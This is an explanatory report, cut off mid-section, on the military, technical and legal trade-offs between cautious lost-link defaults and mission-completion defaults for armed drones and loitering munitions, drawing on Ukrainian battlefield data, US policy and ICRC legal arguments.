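# Cautious defaults or mission completion when uncrewed weapons lose contact with their operators

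## What can an uncrewed weapon do when it loses contact with its operator?

An uncrewed weapon is an armed aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no one aboard. Some are large and reusable, such as the MQ-1 Predator, which carried two laser-guided missiles and needed a pilot and a sensor operator. US Air Force crews in Nevada flew it over the Middle East. Others are loitering munitions, explosive drones that circle an area until an operator assigns them a target or they find one themselves, then fly into it. Most uncrewed weapons depend on a radio link to their operators for at least part of a mission, and that link sometimes fails.

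Lost link is the loss, through accident or enemy action, of the communications an operator uses to control an uncrewed system and receive its sensor data. The weapon can then no longer receive instructions, so a programmer, commander or pilot has to choose its behaviour beforehand. That choice is the lost-link default. A cautious default ends or suspends the attack, while a mission-completion default continues it without further human input.

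### What the link carries and how it breaks

An operator sends commands to an uncrewed aircraft over an uplink and receives its status over a downlink. Losing either one counts as lost link, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to air traffic controllers from the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator. On a military drone, the downlink also carries the video that gives the operator their only view of the target.

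*Lost Link*, on the flight-training site CFI Notebook, lists the everyday causes of lost contact as interference, equipment faults, terrain and excessive distance. In war, jamming, which drowns a signal in noise, and spoofing, which replaces it with a false one, can also cut contact.

An aircraft that can receive commands but can't send data back can be in more danger than one with no link at all. On 8 March 2016 a Predator crew lost both the uplink and the downlink when their control station locked up. They switched to a second station, saw for a few seconds that the aircraft was flying its preset route home, and then lost the downlink again. According to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017), they assumed the aircraft was still on its way back. But the uplink had recovered, and the aircraft had left that route and was following commands from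 the second station. The lever that had controlled the camera zoom now controlled the throttle there, and it was set to idle. The Predator descended under commands the crew didn't know they were sending, and most likely hit the ground.

GPS gives an aircraft its position but does not carry its operator's commands, so a drone can lose one and keep the other. An enemy who jams control links will often jam navigation signals too, which leaves the drone with fewer options. DJI (2021) warns owners of its Mini 2, a small consumer drone, that the aircraft cannot return home on a weak GPS signal and will instead hover for a while and then land. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the guide to the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, sets out a general rule that when two failures call for different responses, the aircraft follows the more severe one. An aircraft set to return on one failure and to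 land on the other will therefore land. That is sensible for a camera drone over a park, but an armed drone over enemy territory would come down among the enemy. A weapon that carries on with its mission is also affected, since it needs some other way of knowing whether it is still inside the area its commander assigned.

### The possible defaults

In rough order of caution, an uncrewed weapon that has lost its link can do six things.

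1. Return. The aircraft flies a stored route to a base or recovery point. Predator pilots entered this route, the "emergency mission", themselves and had to keep it current. The crew in the 2016 accident had just flown past a waypoint they had forgotten to update.
2. Loiter and retry. The aircraft circles and listens for the signal. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, a guide to another open-source autopilot, gives the reason for circling: as the aircraft's orientation changes, it may pick the signal up again.
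3. Land or ditch. The aircraft comes down where it is or at a planned spot. The FAA expects lost-link procedures to include flight termination points for cases where recovery is not feasible.
4. Self-neutralise. The weapon destroys or permanently disarms itself. Some loitering munitions have no means of recovery and self-destruct when a mission is aborted, according to the entry *Loitering munition* on Kris Yotam's wiki.
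5. Continue to a target that a human has already selected.
6. Search for and attack new targets.

The first four are cautious defaults and the last two are mission-completion defaults. The cautious ones are only loosely ordered, because a live warhead intact in a field may be more dangerous than one that has blown itself up in the air. The idea of self-neutralisation is much older than drones. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines, in the text that the US State Department reprints, forbade unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them.

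Weapons that can do the last two already exist. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the legal site Just Security, describes early versions of the American Switchblade 600 loitering munition, which could keep pursuing a selected target after the data connection failed. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could correct their flight and strike after losing the signal. Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, found and attacked radar emitters by itself. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence reported in use in February 2025, can reportedly select targets without an operator.

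### Who selected the target

The step from the fifth default to the sixth is the largest on the list, and it is where US policy draws its main boundary. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has activated it, can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The directive has been under orders for revision since June 2026.

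A working link is not part of either definition. A missile that homes on the tank its operator chose remains semi-autonomous after it loses radio contact. The department expressly includes "fire and forget" munitions in this class, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the probability that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The longer the delay between the operator's choice and that moment, the more time other vehicles have to drive into view.

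The boundary is harder to maintain when the target is a group. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. An operator with a link could look at each tank and choose again. Without a link, the weapon has to match what its sensors detect against a description, and the fifth default becomes harder to distinguish from the sixth.

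Outside observers also have difficulty telling whether a weapon chose its own target or attacked one that a person picked before launch. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but STM, the manufacturer, disputes this. The lack of a connection doesn't settle the dispute, because a weapon can make either kind of attack without one.

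The directive does not require a weapon to stop when it loses its link. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must either terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input, and without a link it can only terminate. On a plain reading, then, a US weapon that has lost contact may finish an approved attack, but only within those limits.

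### Fail-safe, fail-deadly and the trouble with "safe"

A device is fail-safe if its failure causes minimal harm. The US Air Force borrowed the term for nuclear bombers. In a 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, it told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that bombers launched on warning would fly to a set point and turn for home unless they received a "go" word. In tests the word had reached 95% of the aircraft, so about one bomber in twenty would have abandoned an ordered attack. The Air Force expected to close most of that gap. It also pointed out that, unlike missiles, these bombers could return after a false alarm.

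Fail-deadly is the reverse arrangement, in which a breakdown leads to an attack. Nuclear strategists use the term for systems that would retaliate even if nobody survived to give the order. In a presentation on autonomous weapons, Scharre (2018) asks whether any such weapon fails safe or fails deadly. The second label needs some care with drones, because a doomsday device starts killing because the signal has stopped, while a loitering munition set to finish its attack is doing what a person had already told it to do. Losing the link removes the chance of a recall, an order that stops an attack already under way. Bystanders can die under either mission-completion default, but only the sixth has the weapon aim, after the link is lost, at people or objects that no operator had selected.

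"Safe" is the less obvious of the two words, because the way a weapon fails can protect one thing and endanger another. Self-destruction in the air keeps the weapon out of enemy hands but drops debris on anyone living below. Returning saves the aircraft but lets the target escape, which may lead to the deaths of soldiers the attack was meant to protect. A straight route home may also cross the border of a country that has stayed out of the war, which endangers peace with that country. An aircraft that lands may still be lost. Task & Purpose reported that after a fuel-system fault brought down a US MQ-9 Reaper in August 2025, US forces destroyed it where it lay rather than recover it.

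Civil regulators can mostly avoid choosing between caution and the mission, because for them a safe drone is one that hits nothing and behaves as air traffic controllers expect. Making drones predictable still takes work. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012), a student project for the research corporation MITRE, started from the complaint that manufacturers and operators all used different lost-link procedures, which made the aircraft less predictable for controllers. By contrast, the glossary of the US Department of Defense's directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements (force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack) to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It adds that this does not mean making the risk as low as possible by never engaging targets.

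### One armed drone, from silence to the end

Suppose a drone with one missile is following a truck. Its operator has selected the truck and a commander has approved the strike, but then the drone loses contact with the operator.

When an uncrewed weapon loses contact, it at first carries on as before. An aircraft under manual control keeps following the last command it received, which is why PX4 advises a short limit on how long the autopilot waits before it counts the signal as lost. A second delay usually follows, during which the aircraft holds its position and waits for the operator to reconnect. Without that delay, every brief interruption on a long flight would send the aircraft home. Some drones keep working during this delay. A Skydio drone continues an automated task until the timer runs out, but hovers if a pilot was flying it by hand.

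The length of that timer matters a good deal on a weapon. If the attack run takes thirty seconds and the timer is set to sixty, a drone that continues its task while the timer runs will strike before any cautious default can begin.

If the link comes back in time, the operator finds the truck again, or fails to, and decides afresh. If it does not, the endings diverge:

- Set to return, the drone carries its missile home and the truck drives on.
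- Set to loiter, it circles until fuel runs low, and then it needs another default to say what comes next.
- Set to land, it leaves a missile on the ground for whoever arrives first.
- Set to self-neutralise, it costs its owner an aircraft and the enemy nothing.
- Set to continue, it fires at the truck. If a bus has pulled up alongside, or the men in the truck have climbed out with their hands raised, the operator cannot see it and could not call off the strike anyway.
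- Set to search, and with the truck gone, it looks for something else that fits the description in its software.

American Predator and Reaper drones that lose contact are programmed to circle or return to base until the link is restored, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. The programming does not always take effect. A Predator flying from Incirlik in Turkey lost its satellite link on 21 August 2017, never attempted its emergency mission and crashed, as reported in Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019). Two weeks later, another crew lost video and control within a minute of taking over a Predator at 13,000 feet. It should have flown its emergency mission, but searches along that route found nothing, and US Air Force investigators never located the wreck. The US Air Force found that a third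 Predator lost its usable downlink in February 2016 but still responded to commands, so its emergency mission never started and the crew flew it into a spin.

### Products on sale already differ

Many civil drones fly home when they lose contact with their operator. DJI drones respond after three seconds without a signal from the controller, or twenty seconds over Wi-Fi, and the owner can set them to return, hover or land.

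DeltaQuad's Evo Tactical drone, by contrast, continues its mission by default if it loses communication while executing a mission plan. The settings page in its manual, *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, lists "Return mode" as the default action after sixty seconds, but a warning further down the page makes an exception for mission plans. DeltaQuad explains that crews fly some missions with a "stealth switch" on, and on those flights a loss of communication is expected. A drone that turned back whenever it lost contact would be useless for those missions. The setting controls flight, not weapons release, but the same reasoning would easily apply to an armed aircraft.

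Some civilian drones also continue their missions after losing contact. In *Failsafe actions*, SPH Engineering, which sells flight-planning software for DJI drones, says that a drone in automatic mode that loses its control signal will by default finish its mission and then return home. An earlier version of the PX4 autopilot, described in *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, ignores the loss of remote control during a planned mission unless the user changes the setting. DeltaQuad describes its "terminate" option in almost the same words as PX4, so it may have adopted some of this behaviour along with the software. In all three products, the response depends on whether the aircraft already has a plan to follow. A surveyor mapping a quarry wants the last row of photographs, and the worst likely result of carrying on is a damaged drone. DeltaQuad still cautions its customers that many local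 laws require the return setting.

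## What is the military case for carrying on?

The military case for a mission-completion default starts with jamming. In a major war, each side will jam the other's radio links wherever it can, and anyone with a cheap transmitter can stop a weapon that abandons its attack whenever it loses its link. Armies can protect some links, but they now launch too many drones to give each one a protected channel and its own pilot. Abandoning an attack can also mean losing a moving target, such as a supply truck that may be gone by the time the drone reconnects or a second one arrives.

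Most of the evidence for the military case comes from Ukraine. It mainly concerns small, cheap drones, and much of it relies on claims by people who fly or sell them.

### What jamming costs

By spring 2023 Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Russian forces had roughly one large jamming system for every 10 km of front, and Ukrainian forces estimated that every Russian infantry platoon had at least one smaller anti-drone system. The monthly total doesn't separate drones lost to jamming from drones that soldiers shot down or pilots crashed.

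*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months as a volunteer with a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. The team flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive quadcopters that a pilot steers through video goggles. It lost 31% of its sorties to enemy jamming, about 3% to Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned it about, and at least 3% to interference from other drones. Forty-three percent hit the intended target. The success rate drops to between 20 and 30% if it includes missions the team turned down because of weather, technical faults or interference.

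These figures come from one team in one of the sectors of the front with the heaviest fighting, and Jajcay does not say how many sorties it flew. The figures still allow a rough estimate. Of every hundred drones the team launched, 69 escaped enemy jamming, and 43 of those (62%) hit their targets. If the jammed drones would otherwise have hit as often as the rest, immunity to jamming would have raised the hit rate from 43% to about 62%.

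That is a large gain over a drone that crashes. The team's drones had no compass, satellite navigation or inertial sensors, so they could not have flown home. A more capable aircraft programmed to return can try again, so its gain from carrying on is smaller than in the Ukrainian figures.

Pilots already had a crude way of carrying on without a signal. When a hill or building was about to block the signal near the ground, they would fly the drone higher, point it at the target and hope its momentum would take it there. The drone often missed anything as small as a doorway.

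### What onboard guidance adds

Terminal guidance replaces that momentum with software, which steers the drone through its final approach after the pilot has confirmed the target. The main figures on its value come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

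Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed with CSIS's figures, but CSIS did not run a trial, and manufacturers have an interest in high figures. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but a rise in the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% could be anywhere from 3.5-fold to eightfold. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time without guidance, so their improvement would be between 1.4-fold and 2.7-fold. Some of the benefit therefore comes from making up for poor piloting rather than from defeating jammers. Jajcay's team succeeded 43% of the time, which is within the range for skilled pilots, and its estimated 62% without jamming is a little below what CSIS reports for guided drones.

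Guidance works against jamming partly because many jammers have a short reach. The portable ones that Russian units place around valuable equipment cover about 200–300 metres, and a drone can lock on to its target from outside that zone. CSIS describes how a pilot does this with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system:

1. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows the strength of the signal and the level of interference.
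2. If the drone meets jamming on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds its height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.
3. The pilot finds the target on the video feed and locks on.
4. The software flies the rest of the way, with or without a link. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections.

A comparable module from The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, costs $50 to $100. Jajcay estimates that the materiel for one FPV sortie costs about $500.

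In September 2025 a drone pilot with Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press (2025) that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles moving over rough ground. Manufacturers claim that VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h.

The technology has spread quickly since. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, judges that the jamming problem Jajcay described has largely been solved. AI targeting reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The longer-range drones include the Hornet, an American loitering munition with a range of more than 200 km. In September, Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reported that a defence source had told Janes, the defence publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000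 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting.

Figures like these show how widely Ukraine uses guided drones, but not how often they hit. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles by intermediate-range drones in May 2026. Dividing that by the number of Hornets would not give a hit rate, because analysts counted only the strikes they could assess, on one kind of target, in a different period. *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) counts verified strikes by all types of drone, but not launches. The interview figures from 2025 remain the main evidence of how guidance affects accuracy.

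### Cheap jammers, scarce pilots and moving targets

A cautious default makes a jammer a very good defence. If the drone turns for home when it loses contact, a soldier with a jammer can save the target without hitting the drone or even seeing it. The jammer uses no ammunition and is ready for the next drone. Jajcay recalls Ukrainian infantry switching on portable jammers as soon as they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was.

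Jamming a frequency also stops the jamming side's own drones from using it, though. And a long-range drone that can fly through jamming still has to get past guns and missiles. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* takes its headline figure from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

Jajcay drew a different lesson from the team's losses. Mortars can't be jammed, a mortar shell costs less than $100, and Jajcay could not remember a single strike on a target beyond mortar range. Jajcay advises NATO armies to buy mortars first, then a smaller number of better loitering munitions that resist interference. If Jajcay is right, armies can deal with jamming without letting drones attack without an operator.

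A harder argument to rebut is that radio frequencies and trained pilots are scarce relative to the number of drones. In *The Autonomous Battlefield*, a Foreign Affairs article, Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) give an estimate of 200,000 remote-controlled drones launched in Ukraine every month, or nearly 280 an hour. According to Jajcay, as many as a dozen drone teams in busy sectors competed for a handful of frequencies and sometimes waited half an hour for one. Better radios would relieve some of that crowding, but pilots would still be scarce. The basic Ukrainian course takes about five weeks and real skill takes months, whereas soldiers can learn to use guided drones in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS.

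Russian developers are trying to have each pilot control several drones. A source in Russia's arms industry told the state news agency Tass that AI lets an operator switch between FPV drones while the others fly on cruise control, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. With such a design, nobody is steering most of the drones at any given moment, even when every link works.

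Yet a shortage of pilots is a stronger reason to automate flying than to automate the choice of target, which takes much less of a person's time. On the Bumblebee, a small American drone, software identifies possible targets "which the human operator then chooses from", according to a source close to the manufacturer quoted in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). Ukraine's drone forces have received tens of thousands of these drones. So an army can use drones in very large numbers and still have people pick the targets, as long as it can reach each drone when a target has to be chosen.

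Delay is a bigger problem when the target is moving. CSIS reports lags of two to three seconds in the signal between pilot and drone. In that time a truck at 80 km/h covers between 44 and 67 metres, so a pilot may need onboard tracking even when the link works. Sending another drone takes much longer. Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to impact in the best conditions, enough for the same truck to drive 20 km. A refinery or a bridge doesn't move, so if a drone turns back, its owner loses a sortie and perhaps the element of surprise but can attack it later.

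### Orders written in advance

Petraeus, a retired US general who commanded in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Flanagan make the most sweeping argument, that the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose. They write that Ukrainian operators now routinely launch weapons knowing that jamming or spoofing will break the link within minutes, so success depends on how well the operators have programmed the software that takes over. When jamming cuts a link, more and more Ukrainian and Russian systems continue their missions until an operator regains control or the mission is complete.

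The two want commanders to give most of their orders before launch. These would specify permitted and prohibited actions, geographic boundaries, time limits, conditions for aborting and how to respond to unforeseen events. In their example, a commander lets weapons strike armoured vehicles moving inside a defined corridor, but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. If the link is lost, nobody can give that confirmation and the weapon has to leave those targets alone, so even this design includes a cautious default.

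Petraeus and Flanagan's claim about who will win is a forecast, since the formations of cooperating weapons they have in mind don't exist yet. They acknowledge that when they wrote in March 2026, there were still only thousands of drones with AI targeting, compared with millions of remotely controlled ones. One of their own examples also counts against their claim. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only uncrewed systems. People controlled the machines throughout, and the brigade lost none to jamming, which Petraeus and Flanagan attribute to careful planning and disciplined communications.

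Matthew Corbett, a US Army lieutenant colonel at the Army Cyber Institute, makes a narrower proposal in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He draws on commander's intent, a statement of what an operation must achieve that lets soldiers work out new tasks when the original plan fails or they can't reach headquarters. Corbett would turn the most concrete part of that statement, the "key tasks", into instructions that a drone can follow after it loses contact with its operator.

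The essay gives a reconnaissance mission as an example. A ground unit has a ranked list of enemy systems to find and a set of areas where it expects them. It launches its drones, some of them possibly armed, and jamming soon cuts them off from their operators. Each drone reverts to its key tasks and visits the areas in order. If the enemy is also jamming GPS, the drone calculates its position using motion sensors and a map it builds of its surroundings. Software compares the camera images with the list, and when something matches, the drone estimates the target's coordinates. It then flies back towards where it lost contact, and on towards its operator, until it can transmit what it found. The unit can then order an artillery strike and give the drone a new task.

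Corbett's drone completes its mission without attacking anything. It would use force by itself only if a commander had made destroying the target one of its key tasks. Corbett acknowledges that using force without explicit human approval is debated, particularly because a machine may misidentify targets where civilians live. Reporting back takes time, however, and a missile launcher may have moved by the time the artillery fires. The coordinates are also no more accurate than the drone's estimate of its own position. Corbett believes the necessary techniques exist but knows of no military system that combines them.

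For many missions, Corbett's plan would give commanders much of what they want from a drone that carries on, because the drone keeps searching and a person still decides whether to strike. The plan falls short when the target will be gone before the drone can report, which is also when the case for letting the drone strike on its own is strongest.

### Is it any different from a fire-and-forget missile?

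A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch, and nobody expects it to turn back because its crew can't contact it. If a soldier may fire one at a tank, it is hard to see why a drone should break off an attack on the same tank because it has lost contact with its operator.

The comparison works well at short range. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses a 300-metre jamming zone in about 11 seconds. CSIS says such drones recognise targets in combat at an average distance of one kilometre, which takes 36 seconds to cover at that speed. The pilot saw the target moments before the link failed, and would have had little time to reconsider even with a perfect signal.

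Flight time weakens the comparison, though not by itself. At the same speed, a drone would take two hours to fly 200 km. Cruise missiles also fly long distances unsupervised, but they fly to fixed places that planners can study beforehand. CSIS describes similar preparation for the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone. One of its operators usually receives a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission, with satellite images and minute-by-minute timings. Planners can't prepare this way for a target they haven't found yet, such as a truck. Even at a fixed target, people may arrive during a long flight without the operator seeing them.

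The comparison gets much weaker once the weapon has to search. If a vehicle travels at speed *v* and nobody has seen it for time *t*, it may be anywhere within an area of π(*vt*)². For a truck at 60 km/h, that is about 1 square kilometre after 36 seconds and roughly 1,260 square kilometres after 20 minutes. Roads make the search area much smaller, but the weapon will still pass many vehicles that resemble the one it lost, a problem that a seeker avoids if it has kept the truck in view the whole time.

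Target selection matters most, and it is where US policy draws its main boundary. A missile crew has seen the tank it fires at, but a drone sent to attack trucks on a stretch of road may hit one that nobody has looked at. As with the Kargu-2 drones in Libya, outsiders can't always tell which kind of attack the Hornet is making. Janes says the Hornet's system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, while RSIS calls its homing semi-autonomous. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the manufacturer would not comment on the piloting system, and that it was very difficult to establish what part AI plays in the decision to strike.

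A missile also can't return, whereas many drones can. That difference disappears for a single-use drone with no means of landing. It also matters less when a crew expects to lose the link within minutes, as Petraeus and Flanagan say Ukrainian crews do. Such a crew has to be as sure of the target before launch as a missile crew does. The comparison with missiles therefore supports finishing an attack on a target that a person chose and the weapon still has in view, but it offers little support for sending a weapon to look for a new target.

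### Keeping the operator connected

The main reply to the case for carrying on is that armies can build links that jamming doesn't break. Both sides in Ukraine have done this with fibre-optic cable, which the drone unwinds behind it as it flies. The link has no radio signal to jam, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber-optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast in 2026* (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone operator's estimate that the Russian share is 90% in attacks in the combat area.

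The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that Russian fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before Ukrainian troops withdrew in March 2025. These drones are the best evidence against the claim that jamming forces armies to let weapons attack alone, because both armies have used them to keep a person in control at short range.

Cable has several limits:

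- **Range.** The operator cited by Gwara Media says that Russian cables have grown from 20–30 km to 50 km. A Hornet flies four times as far.
- **Handling.** The spool makes a drone larger, heavier and slower, and so easier to shoot down, according to an analyst in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*. Jajcay adds that the drone can't circle a target or double back without risking a tangle, which rules out most loitering.
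- **Cost and supply.** With 10 km of cable, a drone cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one in 2025. An officer in the National Guard's Khartiia unit said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) that the state directly supplied at most a third of what units needed. Deliveries have since risen sharply. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) gives a total of 374,000 for 2025, which means about 344,000 more arrived in under four months of 2026, despite sharp swings in the price of components.
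- **Pilots.** A drone on a cable still needs someone to fly it.

A cable can also snag and break, so even these drones need a lost-link default.

Relays extend a radio link past hills and buildings, often using a second drone that hovers between the pilot and the first, but CSIS found that they are not always available or reliable in fast-changing conditions. Radios that switch between frequencies are harder to jam. Skydio's X2 drone used fixed frequencies and did badly in Ukraine, and its replacement resists jamming. In a 2024 test, the V-BAT, a US reconnaissance drone, kept working against seven powerful jammers at once. It then flew 95 km into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian forces hit with rockets. But Ukraine ordered more than 200 V-BATs when the manufacturer could build only 120 a year, and Ukrainian factories were making millions of small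 drones.

Satellite links have the longest range and are difficult to jam, but a company or a foreign government can switch them off. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that from January 2026 Russian developers fitted Starlink terminals to drones in large numbers, which extended the drones' range. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, then limited service in and around Ukraine to registered users. This left large gaps in Russian communications, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*.

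Ukraine also depends on Starlink. In August 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian minister, said he had made little progress in persuading Elon Musk to allow Starlink across the Russian border (The Irish Times, *Ukraine seeks Musk's go-ahead to use Starlink-equipped drones inside Russia*, 2026). Euronews reported that by October new restrictions on US satellite services had exposed that dependence again (*Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions*, 2026). According to The Insider, only a few thousand of the roughly 200,000 Starlink terminals in Ukraine use the more resilient military version.

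Ukraine has the strongest reason to let drones carry on alone deep inside Russia, where cables cannot reach and it does not have permission to use Starlink. Even there, it seems to keep some of them under human control. CSIS found that operators still flew the Lyutyi's final approach mostly by hand, in one case against a target more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials would not say how the operators kept the link. In September 2026 a Russian security source told Tass that most Ukrainian drones follow programmed routes, but that those sent against high-value targets remain under active control.

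## What is the case for stopping, and do cautious defaults work?

The main argument for stopping is that the facts that justified an attack can change while the weapon is in the air, and a weapon without a link will detect few of the changes. For example, a commander may approve an attack on a truck because it is carrying ammunition, the road around it is empty, and the nearest friendly patrol is two kilometres away. Any of these facts could change before the weapon arrives. But stopping may not do less harm in practice, because a drone that abandons its attack still has to take its fuel and explosives somewhere.

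### What can change after launch

The longer a weapon is out of contact, the more likely it is that something will happen that would have made its operator call off the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 1% each minute. If a drone loses its link one kilometre from its target and covers the rest in 36 seconds, the risk is about 0.6%. After 20 minutes it is 18%, and after two hours it is 70%. The true rate will be far lower for a warship in open sea than for a truck in a town. But a default of continuing the attack may be reckless when the link fails an hour before impact, even if it is reasonable when only seconds remain.

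A target's legal status can change before a strike. Lawyers distinguish objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, from civilian objects that become targets only because of how an enemy uses them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, discusses this distinction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). If an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front, the vehicle is a lawful target only while that use lasts. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the similar case of a bus that carries troops for a while, then returns to carrying civilians before the strike.

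This is a problem for the military case, which is strongest for moving targets such as supply trucks. A tank will still be a tank when the drone reaches it, but the ICRC points out that a utility truck soldiers have taken over may look just like one a family is using to flee.

People can quickly gain legal protection by surrendering or by becoming too badly wounded to fight. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon. Governments also disagree about the white flag, which Canada and the United States treat as a request to talk and Belgium and France treat as surrender. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law.

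Friendly troops also move. In June 2026, US Senator Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the planned rewrite of Directive 3000.09, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on US and allied forces or on civilians in host countries (Gallego 2026). An ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego added that the prospect of such a response would give an adversary a reason to cause an accident of this kind by manipulating a weapon the United States had fielded in haste.

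Finally, orders change. Another unit may already have destroyed the target, or the two sides may have agreed a truce.

The US military has given up a weapon over similar risks. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly about 110 km, search some 160 square kilometres and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, particularly over larger areas and longer missions. A data link would have solved the problem, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy something new to attack. Work's account is more persuasive because he is a former US deputy defense secretary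 who supports more autonomy in weapons.

### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions an attacker must take to spare civilians. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must call off or suspend an attack once it is apparent that the target is civilian or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, treats these precautions as customary law, which binds every state.

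The article doesn't mention a communications link, so people dispute what it implies. According to Work, some advocates of "meaningful" human control insist that a person must be able to deactivate a weapon at any point in an attack. On that view, a weapon that has lost its link must stop. Others think an attacker can meet the duty before launch by restricting where, when and what the weapon may strike.

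The duty to cancel an attack applies when a problem becomes *apparent*, and the customary version of the rule requires the attacker to do everything *feasible* to cancel. After the link fails, nothing new becomes apparent to the operator, and cancelling is no longer feasible. On a literal reading, the operator would then have no further obligation, and an army could escape the duty by buying weapons it can't recall.

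The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. If a unit could have used a weapon that lets a person intervene, the law may require it to use that weapon. This could matter in Ukraine, where a unit within 50 km of its target may have a fibre-optic drone that jammers can't cut off. But the factors that the ICRC's online casebook lists as relevant to feasibility include the safety of the attacker's own forces and the need to save some weapons for more important targets. A unit with three fibre-optic drones left could reasonably keep them for such targets.

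The two sides also differ over when an attack begins. For the ICRC, it begins when a person activates the weapon and no further human action is needed for it to choose and strike targets, so the duty to cancel lasts for the whole search. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, notes that some attacks can't be cancelled once they have started, such as a missile launch or a shot from a field gun. Commanders must keep checking until launch, but they aren't expected to call back a shell. This comparison suits a weapon that hits within a minute much better than it suits the Israeli Harpy NG, a loitering munition that can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to Jensen's footnotes.

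### The ICRC's position and a lawyer's reply

The ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel continues after the attack has begun. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the laws of war, similarly says that armies can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground.

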